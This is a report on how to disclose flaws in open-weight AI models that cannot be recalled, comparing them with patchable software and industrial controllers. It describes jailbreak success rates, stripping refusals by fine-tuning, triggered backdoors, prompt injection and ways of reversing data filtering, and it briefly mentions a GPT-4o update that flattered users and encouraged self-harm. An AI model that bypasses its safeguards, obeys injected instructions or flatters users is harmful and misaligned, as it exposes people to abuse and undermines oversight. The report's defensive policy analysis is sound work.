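# Disclosing vulnerabilities in AI models that cannot be recalled or patched

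## How vulnerabilities are disclosed, and why published weights are different

In vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw in a product tells the people who can fix it and, usually later, the public. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a condition that lets someone break a system's security or safety policy, whether or not that policy is written down. Programming mistakes can cause vulnerabilities, but so can design decisions, bad configuration and changes in a system's surroundings (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017, *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure*).

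Today, whoever finds a vulnerability usually agrees to tell only the product's maker while the maker writes a fix, and the two go public when the fix is ready. This works well for products the maker can update, but less well for an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can keep a copy of the weights, and a flaw in them stays in every copy.

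### One flaw, from report to installation

React is a free toolkit for building web pages. One part of it, React Server Components, runs on the website's own server, and the cybersecurity news outlet The Record reported that 50 million websites and products contain it. On November 29, 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported that an attacker could run code on such a server without logging in, by sending it a single crafted web request. Davidson was both the finder, who identifies a flaw, and the reporter, who tells the vendor (whoever makes or maintains the product). The vendor here was the React team and Meta, which had maintained the software for years. Davidson sent the report to Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

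According to the timeline in React (2025), Meta's security researchers confirmed the flaw on November 30. By December 1 there was a fix, and the React team began checking it with hosting companies and with other open-source projects that depend on React. On December 3 the team released the fix and told the public about the flaw. Until then, the people who knew about the flaw kept it secret. This agreed period of secrecy is called an embargo, and a change to a product that removes a flaw is called a patch.

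Along with the patch, the React team published an advisory, a public notice that tells people what is wrong and what to do. The team listed the affected and fixed versions, gave the severity as 10.0, the top of the standard scale, and urged everyone to upgrade immediately. The advisory also included a CVE identifier, CVE-2025-55182, the standard public number for one disclosed flaw. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, wrote *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with the US National Security Agency and Japanese, Dutch and British counterparts. According to this guide, an advisory should ideally also give the root cause, any signs of attacks so far, and measures that reduce the danger. The React team deliberately left out the technical details and promised to publish them once the rollout was complete. Davidson's website for the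 flaw, *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), had only a note about giving people time to patch in the space for an explanation.

Davidson could report directly to Meta, so the case did not need a coordinator, a neutral body that passes reports between finders and vendors and publishes the result. CISA does this work, as does CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that has done it since 1988. Householder and colleagues, who wrote their guide at CERT/CC, suggest bringing in a coordinator when the reporter is inexperienced, the parties fall out, many vendors share one flaw, or the flaw threatens infrastructure.

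The last step, installing the fix, falls to the people who run the software, whom Householder and colleagues call deployers. The broader term "holder" also covers anyone who owns a vulnerable device or has a copy of a model's weights. In the React case, holders had very little time. Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for a large number of websites, reported in its *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* that attackers were probing for vulnerable servers within hours of the announcement. A working public exploit (code that uses the flaw) was circulating after about 30 hours, and Davidson released the original demonstrations several hours later. On December 8, ThaiCERT's *“React2Shell” Vulnerability Actively Exploited; Over 77,000 Servers at Risk Worldwide* (2025) reported that at least 30 organisations had been compromised and over 77,000 internet addresses were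 still unpatched. Some of those addresses may have been safer than the count suggests, since Davidson had warned that scanners also flag servers whose hosting company already blocks the attack. Even so, a patch has no effect until it is installed, and CERT/CC's *Deployment* states that the process "isn't over until the fix is deployed".

### Patches and compensating controls

The hosting companies had protections ready on the day of the announcement because the React team had included the companies in the embargo. Many of these protections were filters, which block malicious requests but do not repair the program behind them. Such a filter is a compensating control, a defence outside the flawed product that makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful. CERT/CC's *Analysis and Remediation* makes a similar distinction, using US Department of Defense terms in which remediation removes the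 vulnerability and mitigation reduces its impact without removing it.

Compensating controls can be deployed quickly and can protect people who never hear about the flaw. Cloudflare set its new rules to block by default for both free and paying customers, and by December 11 it had counted 582 million matching requests from attackers and security firms' scanners. But the rules don't protect servers whose traffic doesn't pass through Cloudflare. Attackers also look for ways around filters, and Cloudflare had to add rules against requests that bypassed the first set. React told its users not to depend on the hosts' protections, and Cloudflare wrote that its own were no substitute for patching. CERT/CC's general advice is also that a full fix is preferable in nearly all cases and that mitigation is at best temporary. This advice assumes that a patch exists or is on the way.

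### Three positions on disclosure

React and Davidson practised coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor first and the two agree on a date to tell the public. Some people prefer to disclose less than this, and others prefer to disclose more and do it sooner.

Under non-disclosure, those who know about a flaw keep it to themselves. The argument is that attackers are less likely to exploit a flaw nobody has mentioned, and vendors also want to avoid bad press. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* points out that data on how well this works are hard to find because the flaws are hidden from public view. In a milder version, the vendor privately warns its customers. This can work if the vendor can reach all of them, but it usually can't for widely used or open-source software.

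Under full disclosure, the finder publishes everything, typically including a working exploit, sometimes without warning the vendor. Its supporters argue that users have a right to know what they are exposed to, so that they can defend themselves, demand a fix or buy something else. Publishing the details also lets other researchers confirm that the flaw is real.

The case for coordinated disclosure is that the vendor is usually best able to fix the flaw, and that holders should learn of the danger and the remedy together. The disclosure date is negotiable, sometimes through a third party, as CERT/CC's *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* explains. How much to reveal on that date is a separate choice. React announced its flaw but withheld the details, which CERT/CC calls limited disclosure. This gave holders about 30 hours before someone else's exploit appeared.

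### Why the embargo depends on the patch

While an embargo lasts, most holders are running a flawed product without knowing it. CISA warns that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, because attackers may discover the flaw independently, and that every additional participant makes a leak more likely. The justification for an embargo is that disclosing the flaw early would be worse. Householder and colleagues argue that announcing a problem without a specific remedy can give attackers an advantage until there is one. The embargo is therefore useful because someone is using the time to build a patch.

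Two committees of the US Congress examined this reasoning after the disclosure in early 2018 of Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in widely used processors. The companies involved said they had kept the group of insiders small so that patches would be in place before the public found out. The committees agreed with the principle but objected to the wording. They wrote that a patch that is "available" is not yet "in place", because companies outside the group still had to test and install it. CERT/CC accepted the distinction but replied that nobody can privately notify everyone a flaw affects, so a public announcement is usually the best way to tell people they need to install a patch. It added that installation can lag by weeks or months, and in some cases indefinitely.

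On this view, the embargo ends when the patch is ready because people get the patch through the announcement. Without a patch, the embargo has no purpose or natural end date. A finder can still set a deadline, but no one can use the time to finish a repair.

### What changes when a developer publishes weights

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) uses "open-weight" for models whose parameters anyone can download, modify and fine-tune (train further on new data). The developer puts the parameters on a public site as files. The best-known such site, Hugging Face, held more than 200,000 text-generation models by July 2025. Once the files are public, people can copy and share them indefinitely, and the paper describes such models as having "no undo button". Licence terms are a weak restraint. The paper cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes,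 which the licence prohibited.

When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it acknowledged in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

Published weights lack several things that disclosure normally relies on. Many software products update themselves, and CERT/CC notes that automatic updates also let a vendor see how many customers have installed a fix. A file of weights has no built-in way to do either. The developer can publish a corrected model, but holders have to choose to download it, and the old files keep working. The developer also has no reliable list of holders to warn, because people pass copies to one another. Other people also make derivatives by fine-tuning a model, merging it with another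 or compressing it to run on smaller machines, and these may inherit the original's flaws. NTIA's *Public Safety*, part of a 2024 US government report on open weights, concluded that a release of weights "cannot feasibly be reversed" and that modified versions can spread without the developer's knowledge.

Google met a version of this problem in late 2025 with Gemma, its family of open-weight models. After Gemma fabricated criminal allegations against US Senator Marsha Blackburn, Google removed it from AI Studio, a website where people could use the model on Google's servers. According to VentureBeat, Google said that it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool. In *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), the senator's office objected that developers had already exported the same weights into hundreds of applications and that more than 200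 million people had downloaded the model. Those figures come from a complainant, and a false statement about a person is not a security flaw in the usual sense. But whatever the exact numbers, Google could not change or delete the copies that others had already downloaded.

The people running React wanted their servers to be safe, but someone who holds a model's weights may want the flaw. This further difference may matter more than the missing update channel. A safeguard bypass, for example, is an input or alteration that makes a model give help it was trained to refuse, so a holder with bad intentions has reason to keep the old version. NTIA makes a related distinction, finding that harms the deployer does not want are easier to prevent than harms the deployer intends.

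People can reach a hosted model, by contrast, only through its operator's servers, so any change the operator makes applies to every user at once. If a researcher finds a phrase that defeats the model's refusals, the operator can filter the phrase, retrain the model or withdraw it. When CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI systems, found a way to bypass the protections of OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent with a success rate of about 50%, OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. (That attack combined conventional software flaws with a trick on the model itself, so it does not show how long a fix to the weights would take.) An operator can also protect a hosted model without changing its weights, by using separate models to screen for prohibited material. Anthropic reported that its first filters of this kind cut the success rate of attempted bypasses from 86% to 4.4%. These filters are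 compensating controls, and they work because users of a hosted model cannot switch them off, whereas a person running downloaded weights can leave them out.

It may not even be clear who should receive a report. CERT/CC's *Why We Wrote This Guide* describes an earlier case, a notice that specially crafted inputs can cause errors in classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The inventors of gradient descent had not deployed the vulnerable systems, and CERT/CC could not easily identify the developers who had. It concluded that the vendor may not be best suited to fix some flaws in AI.

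### Other products that are hard to patch

People who disclose vulnerabilities have dealt with hard-to-patch products before. Householder and colleagues point out that a hospital may patch a doctor's desktop computer long before it patches an MRI machine, and that fixing a networked device on a pipeline in a remote forest might require sending someone to the site. Many devices with built-in software need new firmware or physical replacement, and both happen slowly, if at all.

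The most useful comparisons are implanted medical devices, such as pacemakers, and industrial controllers, the small computers that run pumps, valves and production lines. Both stay in service for years. An operator may have to stop a plant to update a controller, and an update that goes wrong in an implant can injure the patient. CERT/CC observes that operators of power grids, water systems and hospital equipment often need extra testing before they install updates. Finders, vendors and coordinators in these fields therefore regularly disclose flaws that will remain in working equipment long afterwards, and they have had to work out what to tell people in the meantime.

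Controllers and published weights can both keep a flaw long after the public learns about it. Unlike a file of weights, though, a controller can't be duplicated by downloading it and eventually wears out, and its owner almost always wants it to be secure. The question is which parts of ordinary disclosure (the embargo, publishing defences before details, the advisory) still protect people when no one can recall the weights, and which work only because a patch is coming.

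## Flaws that stay in published weights, and who can still act

To run a published model, a holder needs the weights file, a loader that reads it into memory, and usually a server program that passes text in and out. Flaws in the loader or server program are ordinary software vulnerabilities. Some older formats for weights files can contain program code as well as numbers, and an unsafe loader will run any code an attacker has put there. The loader's maintainers can release a version that does not run it, and holders can switch to a format that stores only numbers. Server programs also have bugs, which their maintainers fix by releasing new versions, so the usual embargo makes sense for flaws in both kinds of software.

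Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and a flaw in the weights results from how those numbers combine, not from a faulty line of code. To remove it, a developer has to train the model further or train a new one, which produces a new file and leaves every existing copy unchanged. Anyone who finds a flaw in an AI product therefore has to work out first whether it comes from the software or the weights. Weights can have at least four kinds of flaw: safeguards that people can bypass or train away, planted backdoors, memorised personal data, and a tendency to follow instructions hidden in the text a model reads.

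### Safeguards that people can bypass or remove

Developers train models to refuse some requests, usually near the end of training. This training changes how a model responds but leaves most of what it has learned in place, so a user who gets past the refusal, for example by rewording the request, still gets the help they asked for.

*Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, November 2025) measured how often this works on eight open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Zhipu AI. The researchers work at Cisco, which sells security products for AI. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts from Cisco's own collection, then ran 499 conversations across the models, averaging five to ten turns each. In the conversations, they used another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, as the attacker. They gave it 96 harmful aims and five strategies for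 pursuing each one, and it adapted its messages to the replies it received.

On average, 13.11% of the single prompts succeeded, compared with 64.21% of the conversations. Mistral Large 2 had the highest rates for both, 21.97% and 92.78%. Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had the lowest rate for single prompts, 6.35%, but their rates for conversations were 54.20% and 39.66%. Google's Gemma 3 had the lowest rate for conversations, 25.86%, which Chang and colleagues attribute to Google's emphasis on safety. The Gemma version they tested was also by far the smallest of the eight models, with 1 billion parameters, so the comparison between developers is rough. The percentages are rough too, because GPT-3.5 Turbo judged whether its own attacks had worked, and Chang and colleagues warn of errors in both directions. The gap between single prompts and conversations is still probably too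 large to be a judging error, so a developer who tests only single prompts could badly underestimate the problem.

A bypass can also work on the successor to the model it was written for. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026), a report from the research group FAR.AI, found that a bypass already public for DeepSeek-V3.2 worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the model that succeeded it.

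Anyone with the weights can also remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough to undo current defences that developers add by fine-tuning. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Every open-weight model has this vulnerability, and nobody needs to discover it. Someone who can fine-tune a model gains little from learning about a new prompt that has the same effect.

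Safeguards can also weaken by accident. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safeguards while fine-tuning it for another purpose, and standard tests often missed the change. Developers who fine-tune a model may therefore not know that their version is less safe than the original.

### Backdoors, memorised data and hidden instructions

A backdoor is a behaviour planted in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an unusual phrase. An attacker can plant one by slipping examples into the training data, or by fine-tuning a published model and uploading the result under an attractive name. The model behaves normally in tests because the testers don't know the trigger. Casper and colleagues consider open-weight models especially exposed, since they often go through many rounds of modification by people in different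 countries, any of whom could add a backdoor. The person who published the flawed version may be the attacker, in which case reporting the flaw to them is useless.

During training, a model may store some passages word for word without anyone intending it, particularly passages that occur many times. A user can sometimes extract them by supplying the opening words. If a stored passage contains someone's home address or a working password, every copy of the weights contains it too. Chang and colleagues found that the success of attempts to extract information such as training data varied from model to model.

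The fourth flaw, prompt injection, arises because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it is working on as a single stream of text, and cannot reliably tell them apart. An attacker who can put text where the model will read it, such as on a web page or in an email, can therefore try to give it orders. The worst result is a bad summary if the model can only write summaries, but if it can send email or run commands, the attacker may be able to do those things through it. All current language models have this weakness to some degree, so it resembles the flaw CERT/CC described in its gradient-descent notice, which affected a whole class of algorithms.

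### Who gets hurt

Backdoors and prompt injection mostly harm the model's holder. A company whose email assistant forwards private messages to a stranger wants the flaw gone and will usually act if warned. Such holders are in much the same position as the people who ran React.

A safeguard bypass can help someone with a copy of the model harm people who have no control over it and may never learn that it was used. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The people who use these modified models chose them because they lack safeguards, so they will not install a fix.

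The same bypass can also hurt the holder. Suppose a shop runs an open-weight model as a chatbot on its website, and a visitor talks the chatbot into writing abuse. The shop holds the weights and would welcome any defence against the visitor. If the visitor instead downloads the model and uses the same prompt at home to get help with malware, the holder is the attacker. This difference affects how much a finder should publish, because only the shop would use a warning to protect itself.

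When memorised data harms someone, that person is usually neither the developer nor a holder of the weights, and may never have used the model.

The table sets out what each party can still do about each flaw after release.

| Flaw | Developer | Hosting companies and model hubs | Deployers | People outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard bypass | Train a more resistant successor; warn deployers | Hosts filter requests and answers; hubs remove versions built for abuse | Check inputs and outputs; keep the model to one subject | Guard the materials and computers an attacker needs |
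| Backdoor | Publish a clean version and say how to recognise the bad one | Hosts stop running it; hubs remove it and label its derivatives | Switch to another model; limit what the model can do | Test suspicious uploads and publish the results |
| Memorised personal data | Train a successor without the data | Hosts block the data in answers; hubs add a warning or remove the file | Check outputs for personal details | Cancel an exposed password or change a phone number |
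| Prompt injection | Train a more resistant successor | Hosts screen incoming text | Limit permissions; have a person approve risky actions | Remove the planted text from websites and inboxes |

### Why a corrected model does not replace the old one

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025, outsiders found that an update to GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored an earlier version. It couldn't fix a flaw in gpt-oss-120b this way, because people were downloading that model more than 3 million times a month, and everyone with a copy would have to install a corrected version and check that it still worked for their purposes.

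The UK AI Security Institute recommends that a developer in this position halt downloads to slow the spread, then release a safer replacement, which can make the flawed model obsolete sooner. AI models improve quickly, so many holders will switch to a better one whether or not they care about the flaw, though those who want the flaw are the least likely to switch.

Correcting a model does not automatically correct its derivatives. When a developer retrains a model to remove a flaw, the retraining makes specific changes to the original weights. The same changes may not have the same effect on a derivative, because fine-tuning has already altered its weights or merging has mixed them with another model's. To fix the flaw reliably, the derivative's maker has to start again from the corrected model and repeat the fine-tuning and testing. This takes money and the original data, and a hobbyist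 who uploaded a model two years ago may have neither.

Commercial products have the same dependence. Fortune (2026) reported that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used Kimi, an open-weight model family from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, to help build its coding agent Composer 2. If the version of Kimi that Cursor used had a backdoor, Composer 2 might have it too. Even if Moonshot corrected Kimi, only Cursor could correct Composer 2.

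Government evaluators found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive cyber operations, TechInformed reported. Moonshot has since released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it had already released K3's weights, so people who have them can keep using the older model.

### Defences outside the weights

Since no one can change the copies, most of the remaining defences are compensating controls. How much they help depends on the share of copies they cover.

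Companies that host open-weight models can filter requests and answers, much as Cloudflare filtered web traffic for React. These filters probably cover more of a model's users when the model is very large. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, which take up more than a terabyte of memory even when compressed, so most people likely use it through somebody else's servers. A small model can run on a laptop, with no host to filter requests. Even with a large model, a determined attacker can rent the hardware and leave the filters out. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) lists rate limits, access controls, monitoring and watermarks (hidden marks that identify AI output) among the measures that people escape by running a model independently. The UK AI Security Institute still sees value in releasing filters with the weights, because they can prevent accidents,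 stop unsophisticated users and give deployers something to build into their products.

Model hubs, the sites where people publish weights, can remove a flawed model or put a warning on its page. Removal helps most against a backdoored upload, if the hub acts before many people have downloaded it. Hubs have more trouble finding the model's derivatives, the models that others have built from it. Casper and colleagues write that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify and remove models that break the platforms' rules, because the models are so numerous and varied in design. Researchers have developed methods for working out from the weights alone which models descend from which. A hub could use these methods to copy a warning from a flawed model to its derivatives, so that it reaches people with copies the developer doesn't know about. The UK AI Security Institute notes that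 people can evade such methods with some effort, but it considers the work of building them into hubs' systems the main obstacle.

Deployers can do the most about flaws that harm the holder, and some model developers expect them to. Meta describes developers who use its models as being in control of safety, and Mistral stated in its documentation that Large 2 had no moderation mechanisms. Chang and colleagues advise deployers to give the model narrow instructions, reject off-topic requests, check inputs and outputs for attacks, keep logs, and repeat risk assessments as people discover new flaws.

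Checks on inputs and outputs can only stop attacks they recognise, and attackers adapt. Milad Nasr and others, cited by Chang and colleagues, tested 12 defences for language models. Fixed attacks often succeeded close to 0% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence beat most of the 12 more than 90% of the time. Limiting an assistant's permissions is more reliable because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack. If an assistant can't send email, a hidden instruction to send one will fail, however well the attacker words it. For the same reason, Chang and colleagues advise against letting a model's output directly trigger other services where security is at stake. These limits make the assistant less useful, though, and many businesses want assistants that can act.

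None of this affects an attacker who runs a private copy. Defenders can only make the attack harder at some later point, whatever model the attacker has used. In biology, one such point is DNA synthesis. Someone who wants to build a virus from a genetic sequence needs the physical DNA, and most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies. Many of these companies compare each order with the sequences of dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. This screening works equally well whether the person got help from an old model, a new model or a textbook. It doesn't stop people who order from companies that skip it, or who can make the DNA themselves. In computer security, an attacker with an excellent hacking model still needs a vulnerable server, so the most useful response to some model flaws may be to patch the software that attackers would target.

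### Filtering the training data before release

Developers have few options after release, so much research has gone into what they can do beforehand. The UK AI Security Institute rates training-data filtering as one of the two most important techniques, along with audits in which the auditor has full access to the model. Filtering removes material on a dangerous subject before training so that the model never learns it. Someone who bypasses the model's safeguards then gets much less help with that subject.

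O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. For some models, they used a list of keywords to find and remove documents related to biological threats, between 8% and 9% of the total. In one version, a small classifier rechecked some of the flagged documents, and those it classified as harmless were restored. Compared with the unfiltered models, the filtered ones did much worse on biology questions that experts use as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge, and about as well on other subjects.

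O'Brien and colleagues then tried to put the knowledge back by fine-tuning on scientific papers. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps and about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), more than ten times as long as models with defences added after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly undid the other defences. Most derivatives are made for innocent purposes, and these should therefore keep the protection.

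An attacker with the right data can still undo data filtering cheaply. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimated that a fine-tuning run as long as those in *Deep Ignorance* costs about $50, and that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. They also trained models of up to 3 billion parameters on proteins instead of ordinary text, with and without proteins from viruses. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins but largely spared their performance on other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost ability. The cost rose with model size, reaching $47 to $79 of computing time for the largest.

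These prices don't include the skill and data an attacker needs. Maiwald and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable dataset may not be readily available and that some attackers can't fine-tune a language model. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether the difficulty of getting the data is a real barrier. That difficulty probably varies by subject, since anyone can download published virus sequences, but practical laboratory knowledge is often not written down.

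Better filtering may make it harder to restore the knowledge that was removed. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens about medicine instead of whole documents, which slowed their largest models' learning of medicine by a factor of 7,000, measured in compute. That figure applies to training on the filtered data and doesn't show how quickly someone can teach the model medicine afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured that directly in *DETER*, also using medicine. At about 1 billion parameters, a model trained with medical documents filtered out needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model, while one trained with token-level filtering needed 230,000.

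Glarou and Jaggi then added active suppression. After every 50 steps of normal training, they took one step that made the model worse at predicting a sample of the removed documents. The attacker then needed 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone. In their smallest model, the increase was only threefold, so the method seems to work better in larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the model's training data.

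O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models held out for 300 million tokens, and Glarou and Jaggi's for 100,000. Much of the gap is probably due to the teams measuring different things. O'Brien and colleagues asked factual questions. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts the text of medical papers, and a model can improve at this partly by picking up their style and vocabulary.

Filtering has other limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could answer dangerous questions well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply some of what a model never learned. An additional defence after training reduced this ability, but nothing they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Casper and colleagues conclude from research so far that filtering works best when developers remove a whole scientific field from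 the training data. It does little about general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply, and one attempt to apply it to OpenAI's gpt-oss was ineffective. Casper and colleagues are unsure about filtering out hacking knowledge, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, by filtering its training material. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks but kept general coding skills. On Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81% (Constantin, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, 2026).

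The older K3 had solved 33.3%. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training, so the cuts probably limited what the model learned in that extra training and removed little that K3 already knew. The extra training added 57 points to the score without the cuts and 48 with them. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid advancing what open models can do in hacking, and it measured a score of 85.7% for a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. K3.1 Pro met that aim, but it is still far better at hacking than K3.

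Moonshot's figures are for the model as released and don't show how much fine-tuning would be needed to restore the missing points. The language and protein models in the experiments above had at most 6.9 billion parameters, so the $80 price does not apply to a model with nearly 3 trillion. Fine-tuning a model of that size costs far more, although K3.1 Pro has much less to relearn than a model that lacks all knowledge of the subject.

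Moonshot also released the model in two stages, offering K3.1 Pro through its own apps and servers on October 23 and scheduling the weights for no later than November 4. Casper and colleagues recommend staged releases because developers can watch for problems while access is still limited. If someone had reported a serious flaw before the weights were published, Moonshot could still have corrected it or postponed publishing them.

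## Embargoes when no patch is coming

Even after a model's weights are public, the developer and the person who finds a flaw can still delay disclosing it. The React team and Davidson kept their flaw secret for four days, until the patch was ready. Makers of industrial controllers and implanted devices often have no patch to wait for, so the people who handle reports about these products have had to decide how long to keep a flaw secret when no patch will set the date.

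### How an embargo is set and extended

An embargo usually begins when a finder sends the vendor a report and proposes a date for going public. CERT/CC's *Troubleshooting Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* describes the embargo as a courtesy to the vendor that the reporter or coordinator can withdraw unless the parties have made a binding agreement. Some AI companies' confidentiality terms bind finders, and Chinese law limits what finders may publish.

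The table compares the deadlines in CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* and the *Disclosure Policy* of CERT@VDE, a German coordinator for makers of automation equipment. It also includes the deadlines that Dragos (2022), which sells security for industrial systems, sets for flaws its own staff discover.

| Organisation | Usual deadline | If there is no patch by then |
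|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days after the initial report | Publishes, even if there is no workaround either |
| CISA | Negotiated with the vendor | May publish as early as 45 days after first trying to contact a vendor that doesn't respond or won't set a reasonable schedule |
| CERT@VDE | 45 days at most, as a general rule | Publishes if the manufacturer won't cooperate and the finder agrees |
| Dragos | 28 days for the vendor to acknowledge the report, 90 days to publication | Publishes; extensions are rare |

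CERT/CC considers 45 days a tough deadline for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter one would help. It publishes flaws even when there is no fix because, in its experience, if nobody discloses a flaw responsibly, the people who discover it often feel they have to go public themselves to force the vendor to act, and they often include a working exploit.

These deadlines can move. CERT/CC will usually publish sooner if attackers are already using a flaw, and later if the repair means changing a technical standard or the core of an operating system. CISA considers whether a patch is feasible, whether effective mitigations exist and how long customers will need to install them. Dragos allows 90 days for the vendor to produce "patches or mitigation guidance", so a vendor that can't repair a product can use the time to prepare guidance.

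Dragos contacts only the original manufacturer, which then has to tell any companies that sell the product under their own names. The maker of a derivative AI model is in a similar position to those companies, except that the original developer may not know the derivative exists.

Even reaching the manufacturer can be slow. Claroty, another industrial security company, said it spent months contacting everyone from product support to the chief executive at some vendors, several of which at first mistook its private report for blackmail. Deadlines like Dragos's 28 days prevent an embargo from lasting indefinitely when a vendor doesn't reply.

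CERT/CC suggests agreeing to a vendor's request for more time if the vendor has cooperated and has a reasonable explanation. It considers a vendor unresponsive after at least two weeks of silence if the agreed date has passed, or after six weeks if the parties never set one. The reporter may then publish, ideally sending the vendor a copy a few days ahead.

If the vendor reviews the report and decides to take no further action, CERT/CC considers the reporter's obligation to the vendor over. A vendor that refuses to repair a product or help customers protect it has therefore given up its claim to an embargo. A vendor that can't repair the product but is writing instructions to help customers protect it still has a case for more time.

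### How an embargo breaks

An embargo can also end earlier than planned. If attackers start using the flaw, or information about it becomes public, CERT/CC advises everyone involved to publish whatever guidance they have immediately. Even a vendor's statement that it is working on the problem can help the people running the product decide what to do.

A second, independent report to the vendor is a weaker warning. It means the flaw is fairly easy to find, so CERT/CC recommends reconsidering the embargo and speeding up the work. The rediscovery rate, meaning how fast others find the same flaw independently, largely determines how long an embargo can be useful.

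AI tools are probably raising that rate for ordinary software. In spring 2026, the researcher Hyunwoo Kim and several Linux distributors agreed to a five-day embargo on a flaw called Dirty Frag. The Decoder reported that third parties who had found the flaw independently broke the embargo within hours. About a week earlier, another team had published a different Linux flaw, found with a one-hour AI scan.

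More reports also mean more secrets to manage. In *Re: Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), a coordinator for large software projects that already limited embargoes to 90 days, described their processes as "bursting at the seams" from the volume of reports.

CISA and its four partner agencies raised the risk of leaks in their July 2026 guide, and that risk grows with the number of participants. CERT/CC therefore advises a shorter embargo when many vendors are involved. It also sees reason to shorten the embargo when a flaw affects many users through products whose makers nobody has identified. This is awkward for products that no one can patch, because their defences often have to come from many separate organisations, all of which would need to know about the flaw before it is made public.

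The lack of a patch has one advantage for defenders. Attackers often find a flaw by comparing the patched software with the old version. The Decoder reported that in one case AI cut this work to 30 minutes, when experienced specialists used to need days. Without a patch to compare, attackers may learn less from a carefully written warning than they would have from the patch.

### Project Basecamp

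On January 19, 2012, a volunteer group called Project Basecamp published flaws in industrial controllers from GE, Rockwell Automation, Schneider Electric, Koyo and Schweitzer without telling the manufacturers first. Reid Wightman of the security consultancy Digital Bond led the six researchers and presented their results at S4, the firm's conference in Miami. Dale Peterson, who ran Digital Bond, listed back doors, weak password storage and ways to change the controllers' programs in *PLC Security*.

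GE's D20, which cost around $15,000 and had a processor from 1987, did worst. According to Threatpost (2012), an attacker who knew a D20's network address and the right command could download a file that revealed its passwords. On the day of the talk, the security company Rapid7 released an add-on that automated this attack in Metasploit, a popular toolkit for testing and attacking computers. Tenable, which makes a vulnerability scanner, released seven checks to help owners find controllers at risk. ICS-CERT's *Increasing Threat to Industrial Control Systems (Update A)* recorded that more attack tools were released on February 14, for controllers from four of the manufacturers. ICS-CERT was then the US government's coordinator for industrial systems, a role CISA now has.

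Dale Peterson's *Project Basecamp* defends the decision mainly by arguing that silence had failed. Manufacturers, consultants and governments had known about many of the weaknesses for years, and GE had stated in a September 2010 bulletin that it would not address the D20's security issues. Peterson included Digital Bond among those who had kept quiet.

Peterson was following the example of Firesheep, a browser add-on from 2010 that let almost anyone take over other people's Facebook or Twitter sessions on a café's wireless network. Researchers had disclosed the underlying weakness more than two years earlier, to little effect. After Firesheep, users complained so loudly that the websites soon offered encrypted connections. Peterson hoped that an easy demonstration would persuade executives at power and water companies to demand secure controllers and pay for them, but did not expect it to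 shame the manufacturers into acting.

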